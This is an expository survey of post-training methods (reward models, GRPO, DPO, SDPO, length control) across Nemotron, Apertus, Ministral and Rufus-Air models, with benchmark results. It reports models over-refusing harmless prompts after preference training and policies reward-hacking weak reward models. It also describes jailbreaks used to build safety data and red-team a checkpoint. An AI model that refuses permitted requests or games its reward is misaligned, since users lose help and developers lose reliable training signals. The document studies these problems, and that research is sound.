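The reward model began as a Qwen reasoning model with 235 billion parameters, about eight times as many as the model it would train. It receives the conversation so far, the user's latest request and two candidate responses. It reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of each response, scores each from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and then compares them on a scale from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). This is a generative reward model, meaning that it writes out its assessment instead of directly producing a single number. NVIDIA chose this type because other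 research had found that it generalizes better and is harder to exploit.

NVIDIA trained the reward model with GRPO, using this reward:

$$R = -10\,I_{\text{format}} - |P_1 - G_1| - |P_2 - G_2| - |P_r - G_r|$$

*P*₁ and *P*₂ are the predicted helpfulness scores, *P*r is the predicted ranking, and each *G* is the corresponding score in the training data. *I*format is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. Suppose two responses have scores of 4 and 2 and a ranking of 2 in the training data. A prediction of 4, 3 and 3 is off by one point on the second score and one on the ranking, so it earns −2. The same prediction in the wrong format earns −12.

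The training data combined HelpSteer3, a newer preference dataset, with votes from Chatbot Arena and synthetic safety examples. NVIDIA showed each pair in both orders to prevent a bias toward the first or second position.

In the safety examples for harmful requests, the preferred response is safe and the rejected one is harmful. NVIDIA often used a jailbreak to obtain the harmful response. For harmless requests, the preferred response helps and the rejected one refuses, so the reward should penalize unnecessary refusals. DeepSeek's safety reward for R1 did not distinguish between harmful and harmless requests.

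During RLHF, Nemotron 3 Nano wrote 16 responses to each prompt. Comparing every pair would have taken 120 judgments, so NVIDIA arranged the responses in a circle and compared each with the next, which took 16. Each response appeared once in first position and once in second, and its base reward was the average of its two scores. If both responses in a pair received the same helpfulness score, the ranking broke the tie. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused most of this method but compared every pair.

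### Keeping the reasoning short

NVIDIA found that responses could quickly get longer during RLHF. Most of the added length was in the chain of thought, although the reward was based only on the final answer. NVIDIA doesn't consider this reward hacking, since more reasoning can improve an answer. But most prompts didn't need much reasoning, and the extra tokens made the model slower and more expensive to use.

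Its solution, Group Relative Length Control, compares responses to the same prompt. If response *i* has a chain of thought of length ℓᵢ, its length weight is

$$w_i = 1 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

The shortest chain of thought gets a weight of 1 and the longest gets 0. NVIDIA subtracts the group's average weight, so that the adjustments sum to zero, and multiplies the result by 0.5 before adding it to the base reward. It separately adjusts the reward for the length of the final answer in the same way.

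Suppose four chains of thought have 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens. Their weights are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0, with an average of 0.5625. The adjustments are about +0.22, +0.09, −0.03 and −0.28. Only relative lengths count, so responses to a hard problem aren't penalized for all being long.

However, the adjustments don't depend on how much the lengths differ. Chains of 1,000, 1,010, 1,020 and 1,040 tokens would receive the same adjustments as chains with much larger differences in length, although no user would notice the difference. NVIDIA could have avoided this by reducing the adjustments when the lengths were close.

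The shortest chain of thought also gets a bonus of 0.5, and the shortest answer another 0.5, but only if the response's base reward is in roughly the top fifth of its group. This condition keeps the model from earning a bonus for brief, poor answers. A good response that is shortest in both parts can gain two points relative to one that is longest in both, which is a large difference when helpfulness runs from 1 to 5.

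NVIDIA reports that Nemotron 3 Nano's verbosity fell by 30% during RLHF without any loss of accuracy. This is the only published measurement of RLHF's effect on the model. The finished model scored 67.7 on Arena-Hard 2.0 and 71.5 on IFBench, a newer benchmark similar to IFEval but with different instructions. Without scores from earlier checkpoints, neither result shows the effect of RLHF.

NVIDIA tested DPO as a possible alternative to RL for reducing tool hallucination, in which the model calls tools that aren't available. It had the model solve 2,000 mathematics and science problems 32 times each, then built preference pairs that favored correct answers and rejected such calls. Fifty steps of DPO cut the share of GPQA responses with hallucinated tool calls from 8.3% to 0.7%, while accuracy rose from 65.2% to 69.2%. NVIDIA left DPO out of the released model because RL had achieved similar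 results. Correcting this fault may take little training, at least when the preference data target it directly.

### Separate stages in Nemotron 3 Super

*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model four times as large as Nemotron 3 Nano, with 120 billion parameters. Its post-training put RLHF after all the other RL:

1. **Multi-environment RL** used 21 environments and 37 datasets, including mathematics, code, instruction following, safety and tool use.
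2. **Software-engineering RL** had the model act as an agent in a code repository, write a fix and receive a reward if the fix passed the tests.
3. **RLHF** used a reward model to improve instruction following, robustness and the general quality of conversations.

The first stage kept most tasks together because, as before, training on one environment at a time severely reduced performance in others. The second stage was separate because an attempt to fix a software bug takes much longer than an answer to a mathematics problem and needs a longer context. Mixing the two would have delayed the faster tasks.

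NVIDIA gives no comparable reason for making RLHF a separate stage. Unlike Nemotron 3 Nano, Nemotron 3 Super had already trained against the preference reward model throughout the multi-environment stage, so the last stage concentrated on preferences rather than introducing them. Putting RLHF last may have prevented the long software-engineering stage from weakening what the model had learned about conversation.

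NVIDIA again started the reward model from the 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, but trained it to follow written principles. These let NVIDIA specify how Super should behave on sensitive subjects, especially safety and questions about its own identity. For example, Super can learn who made it from a principle, but not from a general preference for helpful answers. NVIDIA says Super's RLHF was similar to Nano's, but doesn't specify whether it kept the same length control.

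Much of Super's safety training came before RLHF. During SFT, the model learned from examples whose reasoning covered why a request might be unsafe and whose response followed a matching policy, such as refusing briefly or pointing the user to a helpline. The multi-environment stage then had one environment to reduce unnecessary refusals and another to train resistance to jailbreaks. For the jailbreak environment, NVIDIA repeatedly rewrote prompts to attack an early checkpoint and kept the versions that often succeeded.

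After RLHF, NVIDIA retrained Super's multi-token prediction heads. These extra layers guess several tokens ahead, and the main model checks the guesses together, which makes generation faster. RL changes what the main model is likely to write, so the guesses can become less accurate. NVIDIA trained the heads on the finished model's own responses and froze every other weight, which made the guesses more accurate without affecting the model's helpfulness or safety.

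The effect of RLHF on Nemotron 3 Super is undocumented because the published benchmarks cover only the finished model. It scored 73.9 on Arena-Hard 2.0, compared with 90.3 for the similarly sized GPT-OSS-120B. That is a weak result for a model with a dedicated preference stage, but RLHF may still have raised the score.

Upstage, a South Korean company, uses a similar order for its Korean and English model, Solar Open. RL Phase A trains reasoning, and Phase B trains preference and safety. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes SnapPO, a system that generates responses, scores them and trains on them in three separate processes, saving the results between steps. The model therefore learns from responses generated by a slightly older version of itself, but Upstage can calculate rewards for each subject independently and combine them later, without redesigning the system whenever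 it adds a new goal. The report's main comparison with other models uses the finished Solar Open, so the results reflect both phases.

### RLHF moves into a teacher

NVIDIA changed the order of stages again for a 550-billion-parameter model. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), mixing every task in one RL stage had become difficult because each new environment reduced the others' share of training. NVIDIA kept the multi-environment stage but followed it with two rounds of on-policy distillation from more than ten specialist teachers. It used RLHF to train one of those teachers, a chat specialist, instead of the released model.

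Reward hacking had also become harder to control. NVIDIA found that larger models increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, especially when the reward model was smaller or less capable. Generative reward models helped but still failed in many cases. DeepSeek had kept R1's preference training short, whereas NVIDIA built a larger reward model from Ultra's SFT checkpoint. NVIDIA trained the chat teacher in several rounds, testing it after each one and collecting data to address its weaknesses.

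NVIDIA also used preference rewards when training another teacher model, which specialized in instruction following and factual accuracy. This teacher learned to meet strict requirements and to express uncertainty instead of inventing an answer. NVIDIA mixed RLHF data into the training to keep the teacher's answers helpful and prevent overfitting to those narrow tasks.

The report gives scores at each stage, including Multi-Challenge, which tests longer conversations, and a non-hallucination score. The non-hallucination score rises when a model answers "I don't know" instead of giving a wrong answer.

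| Benchmark | SFT | Multi-environment RL | First distillation | Second distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | 62.3 | 78.4 | 80.0 | 81.7 |
| Multi-Challenge | 53.3 | 60.3 | 62.8 | 63.8 |
| Non-hallucination | 4.8 | 46.3 | 77.9 | 78.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 85.5 | 87.4 | 90.0 | 89.0 |

Most of the gain in instruction following came from multi-environment RL, which raised IFBench by 16 points. RL with checkable rewards evidently doesn't have to harm instruction following if the training tasks include it. Distillation added much less on IFBench but made the model much more likely to abstain on questions it couldn't answer. None of these benchmarks isolates the chat teacher's effect, so the contribution of RLHF is again unknown.

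Results from the newest release suggest that Ultra's chat quality still needed improvement. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that Ultra scored 34.3 on NVIDIA's internal chat benchmark, while the much smaller Nemotron 3.5 Super scored 52.7. The smaller model also used an RLHF-trained alignment teacher, but NVIDIA changed the distillation schedule. Some benchmark scores rose within a few steps and then declined, whereas chat quality improved slowly, so NVIDIA split distillation into two stages. The first emphasized agent tasks and reasoning, with 20% of prompts going to the alignment teacher. The second emphasized chat and images, and the alignment teacher's share rose to 30%. To limit losses on agent tasks and reasoning during the second stage, NVIDIA sent some of the prompts for those skills to a frozen copy of the model from the end of the first.

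Nemotron 3.5 Super scored 70.9 on IFBench, 12 points below Ultra. Super's smaller size is a simpler explanation for the gap than the trade-off between conversation and instruction following that NVIDIA had found in Llama-Nemotron. The earlier Nemotron 3 Super, which has the same number of parameters, scored only slightly higher at 72.6. NVIDIA trained the smaller Nemotron 3.5 Lightning without RLHF, using only SFT and RL on checkable tasks.

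## Preference optimization after RL in Apertus 1.5 and Ministral 3

Apertus 1.5 is a pair of models from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the supercomputing center CSCS. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) gives results on 37 benchmarks after every stage of post-training, along with response lengths and refusal rates. The developers also released the checkpoints. NVIDIA, by contrast, rarely published scores from just before and just after RLHF.

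The Apertus 1.5 models have 8 and 70 billion parameters and can answer with or without a chain of thought. Both went through SFT, then RL on checkable tasks, then DPO. The 8B model then had a short fourth stage, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), guided by a written charter of principles.

The RL stage was broader than DeepSeek's first round of reasoning RL. Its roughly 349,000 prompts included mathematics, code, riddles and image puzzles, as well as 80,000 prompts with instructions that a program could check. Some of these instructions used the same constraint types as IFEval, so IFEval gains at this stage may be inflated, as with Llama-Nemotron. The 8B model trained for 480 steps and the 70B model for 180.

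### Fixed and freshly sampled pairs

The DPO loss is −log σ(β[*h*(*y*c) − *h*(*y*r)]), where *y*c is the chosen response, *y*r is the rejected one, and *h*(*y*) = log(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)) is the change in a response's log probability during the stage. At the start, both values of *h* are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. With β at 0.1, if training raises *h* by 2 for the chosen response and lowers it by 3 for the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.47.

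Because *h* sums changes over all the tokens in a response, a long response affects the loss more than a short one for the same change per token. In one version of the stage, the Apertus team corrected for this by dividing β by the length of each response. The team set β to 25, so a 250-token response has an effective β of 0.1. In tests on the previous 8B model, the best run with this correction gained an average of 5.5 points over SFT, while the best run without it gained 4.1.

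Offline DPO uses preference pairs fixed before training. To build them, 24 models with between 0.5 and 675 billion parameters answered about 246,000 prompts. A large Qwen model scored every answer from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. For each prompt, the answer with the highest average score became the chosen one and the answer with the lowest became the rejected one. The chosen answers averaged 4.90 and the rejected ones 1.13. EuroLLM-1.7B alone wrote 37.5% of the rejected answers. The Qwen judge wrote 21.6% of the chosen answers, so the data may favor its style.

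Online DPO generates the preference pairs during training. The 8B model wrote 12 responses to each prompt and the 70B model wrote eight. A smaller judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored them for helpfulness alone, and the best and worst responses formed a pair. After each update, the updated model wrote the next batch of responses.

Each method has a weakness. Many of the fixed rejected answers contain mistakes that a stronger model would rarely make, so learning to avoid them may change little. Fresh pairs contain the model's actual mistakes, but the chosen answer can only be as good as the model's best attempt. If all 12 attempts are too short, the model can't learn from the pair what a fuller answer looks like.

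### Instruction following with and without RL

Xu and colleagues compared several training routes starting from the same 8B SFT model, with thinking turned off. Multi-IF tests whether a model follows checkable instructions over several turns and in several languages.

| Training after SFT | IFEval | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| Offline DPO | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| Online DPO | 86.1 | 81.4 |
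| RL | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| RL, then online DPO | 89.6 | 84.5 |

Online DPO matched RL on IFEval even though no program checked whether the responses followed the instructions. About 15% of its prompts came from datasets of precise instructions, and the judge evidently gave lower scores to responses that ignored them. Alone, the two stages added 5.9 and 5.6 points on IFEval, and together they added 9.4, so their gains only partly overlapped.

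These IFEval scores use the loose check for whole prompts. Under the strict check, the finished 8B model scores 87.1 rather than 90.0.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fresh pairs, because online and offline DPO also used different judges, scoring criteria and learning rates. An early programming error made one set of online runs keep using responses from the starting model instead of the updated one. The IFEval score still rose from 71.7 to 77.8 in the best of these runs, while offline DPO from the same checkpoint reached 72.6. Training on the model's own responses may therefore matter more than refreshing them after every update.

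Offline DPO did improve instruction following from another intermediate checkpoint, raising IFEval by 2.6 points, but online DPO raised it by 5.7. Combining offline and online preference pairs gave slightly better overall results from that checkpoint, but on the final SFT checkpoints the mixture did no better than online DPO alone. The released 8B model therefore used only online pairs.

### Why the larger model needed both

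Online DPO alone left the 70B model with short, brittle answers. Xu and colleagues tested each method separately, starting from the RL checkpoint. In the table, degenerate outputs are ones that become repetitive, and instruction following is the average of the IFEval and Multi-IF scores.

| Measure | After RL | RL, then offline DPO | RL, then online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat benchmarks | 19.5 | 39.5 | 24.2 |
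| Instruction following | 88.5 | 84.1 | 88.5 |
| Mean response length, tokens | 253 | 501 | 231 |
| Degenerate outputs | 10.6% | 10.6% | 2.2% |

Offline DPO doubled both response length and the chat score, but it weakened instruction following and did not change repetition. Online DPO had nearly the opposite effects. This is consistent with a weakness of training on pairs sampled from the current model, since a model that writes only short answers has no long ones to learn from.

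The released 70B model went through offline DPO and then online DPO. It kept the longer responses, at 495 tokens, while degenerate outputs fell to 3.3%. Instruction following averaged 87.8, so the online stage reversed most of the drop from the offline stage.

### Did RL damage the models?

The next table shows both models' scores across the stages of the released pipeline, again with thinking off. GPT-4.1 judged the responses for length-controlled AlpacaEval and the original version of Arena-Hard.

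| Checkpoint | IFEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | MATH-500 | CommonsenseQA | CulturalBench | Charter alignment | Mean response length, tokens | Average of 37 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B SFT | 80.2 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 43.2 | 50.8 | 71.5 | 33.4 | 347 | 47.3 |
| 8B RL | 85.8 | 20.6 | 19.7 | 47.0 | 27.6 | 72.6 | 34.3 | 359 | 49.3 |
| 8B DPO | 89.6 | 32.7 | 33.6 | 54.2 | 75.5 | 71.6 | 56.8 | 338 | 54.8 |
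| 8B SDPO | 90.0 | 42.7 | 33.8 | 50.2 | 75.3 | 72.0 | 66.7 | 347 | 55.0 |
| 70B SFT | 83.5 | 22.6 | 23.5 | 44.2 | 64.8 | 75.6 | 41.7 | 367 | 52.2 |
| 70B RL | 90.8 | 25.9 | 27.4 | 56.2 | 73.9 | 55.3 | 50.9 | 253 | 55.3 |
| 70B DPO | 89.8 | 59.4 | 66.2 | 63.2 | 77.0 | 77.1 | 72.2 | 495 | 61.2 |

RL shortened the 70B model's responses by almost a third, from 367 to 253 tokens, but slightly lengthened the 8B model's. This is direct evidence that RL can change how a model writes, and preference training then reversed the change. The shorter responses are weaker evidence that RL damaged the 70B model, because the judge's scores for it on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard both rose a little during RL.

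Preference training also took the 70B model well beyond its pre-RL levels. Its responses were 35% longer than after SFT, and its AlpacaEval score was 59.4, up from 22.6. The score is corrected for length, so longer answers probably don't explain the whole increase. The choice of judge still matters. The finished 70B model scored 67.2 with a Llama model as judge, but on the newer version of Arena-Hard, judged by OpenAI's o3-mini, its score rose only from 2.3 to 7.8.

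The clearest losses during RL were on two multiple-choice tests. CommonsenseQA fell by 23 points in the 8B model, and CulturalBench fell by 20 in the 70B model. Both scores recovered fully after DPO. The models probably retained the relevant knowledge through RL, since preference training seems unlikely to have restored it. Both benchmarks compare the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, without having it write a response. RL had trained the models to submit final answers through a special tool, which may have lowered the probability of any answer given without the tool, correct or not.

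Such a recovery can make DPO look more useful than it was. CommonsenseQA accounts for 1.3 of the 5.5 points that DPO added to the 8B model's overall average.

With thinking on, the 70B model's scores on two tests fell during RL and rose again during DPO. Its score on HumanEval, a coding test, went from 65.0 to 37.5 to 59.7, and its score on mLogiQA, a multilingual logic test, went from 42.2 to 33.4 to 44.4. The 8B model's scores on the same tests also fell but didn't recover, and its HumanEval score kept falling, from 51.4 after SFT to 38.0, then 32.6, then 26.2. The difference might be due to the offline DPO stage, which only the 70B model had, or to model size.

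These losses were exceptions. In both models, the average score across thinking-mode development benchmarks rose slightly during RL. It then rose during DPO by 4.2 points in the 8B model and 6.6 in the 70B model. The DPO gains are surprisingly large, given that DPO trained both models only with thinking off.

### Turning a charter into token-by-token corrections

The Apertus charter is a public document setting out how the models should behave. To train the 8B model on it, Xu and colleagues used SDPO, a method introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). Each round works as follows:

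1. The model, called the student, writes a response to a prompt.
2. Qwen3.6-27B reads the prompt, the response and all 11 sections of the charter, then writes one or two sentences on how to improve the response.
3. A frozen copy of the model, called the teacher, receives the prompt with this feedback added. It calculates how likely it would be to write each token of the student's original response.
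4. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's, although the student sees only the original prompt.

This is a form of on-policy distillation in which the teacher's only advantage is the feedback. The teacher never writes a better response. With *x* as the prompt, *y* as the student's response and *f* as the feedback, the loss in *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) is

$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{T}}(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\right)$$

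where π_θ is the student, π_T is the teacher and *y*_{<t} is the response up to the current token. The KL divergence is zero when the two models give the same probabilities.

Suppose a user asks what to do about a colleague who pads expense claims, and the response begins "You must report him." The model receives feedback that it should explain the options and leave the decision to the user. After "You", the student gives "must" a probability of 60% and "could" 40%. The teacher, which has the feedback in its context, gives them 20% and 80%. The loss at this token is 0.6 × ln 3 + 0.4 × ln 0.5, or about 0.38, and training shifts probability from "must" to "could". Later words that the feedback doesn't affect produce almost no loss. GRPO would give every token in the response the same advantage.

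Apertus kept the teacher frozen during training, whereas the original method lets it change, as *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) notes. The stage was deliberately short, with 8,354 prompts from a public safety dataset, a very low learning rate and 117 steps, and took two hours on 128 processors. Xu and colleagues also tried having the model criticize its own responses. This self-criticism aligned the model more closely with the charter (a win rate of 73.2%, compared with 67.4% for the Qwen judge) but lowered its mathematics performance by about 3%.

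DPO raised the 8B model's charter score by 22.5 points without using the charter, and SDPO then added 9.9. The 70B model scored higher still without SDPO. Much of the charter evidently overlaps with what a judge rates as helpful. It is also unclear how much the feedback contributed to SDPO's gain. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) found that self-distillation on GPU code worked no better with feedback than without it. Repeating that comparison with the charter would help show whether the same is true here.

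AlpacaEval rose by 10 points during SDPO, but MATH-500 fell by four and a tool-use test by almost five. The overall average rose by only 0.2. The gains on AlpacaEval and charter alignment alone would have raised it by about 0.5, so scores on the other 35 benchmarks must have fallen slightly on average. On six benchmarks that the team kept out of development, the average fell from 52.6 to 51.7.

### A tokenizer error mistaken for a bad method

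The released 70B model has no SDPO stage because early SDPO runs made it worse, most visibly in mathematics. After the release, the team traced the problem to inconsistent tokenizer settings between the DPO and SDPO runs. The tokenizer converts text into the numbered tokens a model takes as input, so different settings can turn the same conversation into a form the model wasn't trained on.

Training was stable with the settings fixed. Charter alignment improved by 2.4% and coding by 1.1%, while chat fell by 1.2% and most other abilities stayed the same. The gain in charter alignment was much smaller than in the 8B model, perhaps because the 70B model already followed the charter fairly well.

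Without this investigation, the failed runs would have looked like evidence that SDPO harms large models. Other reports of one stage damaging another may be due to similar errors, which readers can't detect from a table of scores.

### The cost in refusals

Preference training made both models far more likely to refuse harmless requests. Xu and colleagues measured this with the hard subset of OR-Bench, which contains harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

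| Model | SFT | RL | DPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 3.6% | 7.6% | 79.0% | 81.5% |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 2.9% | 24.7% | 67.6% | not used |

Some of these prompts are reasonable to refuse, so the trend is more informative than any single figure. But the rise from 8% to 79% in one stage is far too large to be due to a few disputed prompts.

About 11% of the DPO prompts came from safety datasets. If the judge strongly preferred refusals on those prompts, the models could have learned to refuse anything similar, though the team hasn't tested this explanation. The SFT data contained few refusals, so most of the safety training was left to later stages. SDPO added little to the over-refusal, possibly because the judge's instructions included a warning against teaching the model to refuse too much. The 70B model's earlier rise in over-refusal during RL is harder to explain, since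 that stage had no safety prompts.

The models could still be misused despite their extra caution. On HarmBench, the finished 8B model complied with only 1.3% of direct harmful requests but 31.5% of jailbreaks written by people. Its overall rate was 26.5%, down from 35.2% for the previous Apertus 8B. The 70B model's rate fell only from 31.9% to 29.1%. Xu and colleagues say that the main protection against malicious use is the models' limited ability, not their alignment. They didn't publish HarmBench scores by stage, so we can't tell how much protection the additional refusals provided.

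Preference training also made the models about 17 points worse at drawing a box around an object in an image. They still found the right object, but the box was too loose. The preference data contained no images. The team accepted the loss because most other image skills had improved.

### Ministral 3 scores only the answer

The French company Mistral also uses online DPO after RL. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, with separate chat and reasoning versions at each size. Mistral tried adding long chains of thought to the chat models' SFT data. This improved their performance in science and mathematics, but their responses began to include second-guessing and backtracking that didn't suit ordinary conversation.

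The reasoning models start from the pretrained base and go through SFT, two rounds of GRPO, and then online DPO. The first GRPO round covers mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The second adds chat and instruction following. For these tasks, a language model checks each response against a list of criteria, and the reward is the fraction of criteria the response meets. The models have therefore already been trained on general behavior before online DPO begins.

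For each prompt, the model writes two responses and a reward model estimates the probability *p* that the first is better. Ordinary DPO would treat the likelier winner as simply better. Mistral uses both possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. In its simplest form, this loss is

$$-p \log \sigma(\beta\Delta) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-\beta\Delta), \qquad \Delta = h(y_1) - h(y_2)$$

If the reward model gives the first response a 55% chance of being better, the loss is lowest when βΔ is 0.2, so training barely separates the two responses. At 95%, the loss is lowest when βΔ is 2.9. The ordinary DPO loss has no finite minimum, so it would keep pushing the responses apart in both cases. Mistral also adjusts the reward model's confidence to make these probabilities more accurate, and treats any response stuck in an endless loop as the loser.

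Mistral removes the chain of thought before the reward model scores a response, much as DeepSeek scored only R1's summary for helpfulness. This prevents impressive-looking reasoning from raising a response's score, but it also means that a good answer is not penalized for unreadable or needlessly long reasoning.

Liu and colleagues tested preference optimization on the checkpoints from RL. It substantially improved the 8B and 14B models on every chat benchmark they used. The 3B model showed no significant improvement on public benchmarks, but people rated it higher in Mistral's internal tests, so the company released the preference-optimized version. The 3B base model had also been more sensitive to training settings, and different settings might have helped it more.

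Mistral added preference optimization after RL because reasoning models often lag in conversation, as its own did. The experiment doesn't show that RL caused the lag, because there are no chat scores from before RL. The reasoning models had also never been through the chat models' preference training, so they may simply have lacked the skill. Preference optimization brought a further gain after a round of RL with general rewards, which suggests that the models learned something from comparisons between two responses that they hadn't learned from having responses checked against criteria.

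### A late RLHF stage in Rufus-Air

Amazon's Rufus-Air went through an even longer sequence before its preference stage. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) started from the 106-billion-parameter base model of GLM-4.5-Air and ran SFT, then six RL stages for reasoning, code, instruction following and agent tasks, and finally RLHF. They put RLHF last to limit how long the model trained against a reward it could easily exploit. They also included a length penalty in the reward because answers had grown longer during the earlier stages without becoming more useful, the opposite of what happened to the 70B Apertus model.

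Rufus-Air's RLHF stage used GRPO with a public 8-billion-parameter reward model. On the newer version of Arena-Hard, the score rose from 83.1 to 89.1 for hard prompts and from 38.6 to 53.0 for creative writing, still below the official GLM-4.5-Air's 60.3 in creative writing. The other benchmarks that the team monitored moved by at most 1.3 points. Keeping them stable took careful selection of prompts, because one dataset had weakened scientific reasoning and instruction following, and an unfiltered version of the dataset they chose had weakened coding and instruction following. Chang and colleagues also wanted RLHF to make responses less harmful, but their benchmarks don't include a safety test.

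## RLHF before reasoning RL in Nemotron-Cascade

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA models trained with RLHF first, then with RL on instruction following, mathematics, competitive programming and software engineering. If reasoning RL damages an assistant's conversational behavior, these models should lose what they learned from RLHF. The paper reports scores after every stage, which makes it the best-documented case against putting alignment last. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super*, released a few months later, had RLHF at the end.

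The team started from Alibaba's Qwen3 base models and fine-tuned them mostly on responses from DeepSeek models. It trained an 8B model and a 14B model that always think before answering, and a "unified" 8B model that can also answer directly. The table covers the unified model and the 14B model. LiveCodeBench contains programming-contest problems, and SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software bugs to fix. The unified model used thinking on every benchmark except IFEval.

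| Checkpoint | Arena-Hard | IFEval | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B unified, SFT | 70.0 | 70.8 | 72.8 | 56.7 | 26.1 |
| RLHF | 90.1 | 50.1 | 75.0 | 67.2 | 28.2 |
| Instruction-following RL | 88.0 | 90.4 | 75.2 | 66.7 | 28.3 |
| Mathematics RL | 87.0 | 92.1 | 81.9 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| Code RL | 87.8 | 90.7 | 80.5 | 71.5 | 31.6 |
| Software-engineering RL | 87.9 | 90.2 | 80.1 | 71.1 | 37.2 |
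| 14B thinking, SFT | 76.9 | 69.8 | 81.1 | 63.1 | 34.5 |
| RLHF | 93.1 | 56.2 | 81.8 | 72.3 | 38.8 |
| Instruction-following RL | 90.2 | 81.3 | 82.3 | 72.7 | 38.4 |
| Mathematics RL | 89.3 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 72.4 | 39.7 |
| Code RL | 89.8 | 81.8 | 83.5 | 74.8 | 39.6 |
| Software-engineering RL | 89.5 | 81.9 | 83.3 | 74.6 | 43.1 |

### Why RLHF came first

After SFT, the models' responses were repetitive and long. Small models at this stage typically left 15–20% of their AIME answers unfinished with a 32,000-token limit. RLHF reduced the repetition and verbosity, so more of the token budget went to useful reasoning.

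RLHF raised the unified model's LiveCodeBench score by 10.5 points, while the later RL on code added 4.1. For the 14B model, the gains were 9.2 and 2.4 points. RLHF therefore produced about three-quarters of the pipeline's improvement on this benchmark, even though the team had removed mathematics and competitive programming from the RLHF prompts. The gains on AIME 2025 were much smaller, at 2.2 and 0.7 points.

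Wang and colleagues also found that mathematics RL needed far fewer steps when it started from a model that had been through RLHF. They had first tried putting mathematics and code before RLHF and instruction following, but they abandoned that order and give no scores for it. The table therefore shows that a model can end up strong when RLHF comes first, but not how much better this order was.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from learning human preferences. During RLHF, responses were cut off at 12,000 tokens. The reward model normally scored only the final answer, but if the reasoning was unfinished at the cutoff, it scored the whole incomplete response, usually giving it a low score. The preference reward therefore also penalized long reasoning. In Nemotron 3 Nano, by contrast, responses tended to get longer during RLHF until NVIDIA added a separate length control.

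A plain length penalty before mathematics RL might have produced part of the same gain, but Wang and colleagues don't report such a run. Shorter reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because instruction-following RL cut the unified model's reasoning on LiveCodeBench by another 20% and accuracy dropped by half a point. Cutting length seems to help only while the reasoning contains unnecessary text.

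### A large reward model

The team trained the reward model, starting from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, on 82,000 preference pairs to give each response a single score. About 46,000 pairs came from NVIDIA's public HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 datasets, excluding pairs that annotators rated as equal. The team generated the rest by having a stronger model answer the wrong question.

If a user asks how to freeze cooked rice, a language model rewrites this as a similar question, perhaps about freezing cooked pasta, and a stronger model answers the rewritten question. A weaker model answers the original question, and its response becomes the preferred one. The reward model can't separate such a pair by polish alone, so its score has to depend on whether the response answers the question. Asking a strong model to write subtly wrong answers did not work.

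RLHF used prompts from the reward model's training data, because unfamiliar prompts produced misleading scores and sometimes made training collapse. Leaving mathematics prompts in lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 by 2%. A response to an English prompt that contained any other language received ten points less than the lowest score in the batch, a much harsher rule than DeepSeek's language-consistency reward.

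Wang and colleagues trained reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters and ran RLHF with each on an earlier 7B reasoning model. The largest reward model gave the best Arena-Hard scores after a correction for style. With the smallest, the reasoning model raised its reward by writing longer answers, and its accuracy on AIME 2025 ended about three points lower than with the largest. Reward model size changed code scores by less than a point. The smallest and largest reward models had scored 92.0 and 95.2 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, so those scores did little to predict how differently the two would perform in training.

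The 7B reward model also made training unstable. A penalty for drifting from the starting model, a loss averaged within each response, and a cap on extreme rewards together extended stable training from 350 steps to 950. These measures were unnecessary with the 72B reward model. The unified model scored 91.0 on Arena-Hard without them and 90.0 with them.

### Which mode to train

RLHF for a unified model can reward responses with thinking, responses without it, or both. Wang and colleagues tried all three on the 8B model. Splitting each batch evenly between the two modes gave the best overall results on Arena-Hard, AIME and LiveCodeBench, even though they evaluated the model only in thinking mode. Training on direct answers evidently improved the answers that followed a chain of thought.

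Qwen3's fusion stage had produced a similar transfer from direct answers to thinking mode. NVIDIA's SFT data included responses in both modes to the same general prompts, which may have made the transfer easier. At the end of training, the unified 8B model performed about as well on reasoning as the 8B model that always thinks, and it followed instructions better.

The comparison of modes left out IFEval, the benchmark on which RLHF did the most harm.

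### Strict instructions against human preference

RLHF lowered IFEval by about 21 points in both 8B models and by 13.6 in the 14B model, the largest losses from a single RL stage in the pipelines described so far. The reward model gave higher scores to answers that people would like, whether or not they met a word limit or avoided a forbidden letter. Wang and colleagues also point out that the RLHF prompts resembled those in IFEval, so the changes in behavior carried over to the test.

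The conflict also occurs in reverse. In early experiments, using a program that checks instructions as the only reward made the model worse on Arena-Hard, because the program doesn't measure writing quality.

For the models that always think, the team therefore combined the two rewards. A response that breaks an instruction gets 0. One that obeys every instruction gets

$$r = 1 + \sigma(q)$$

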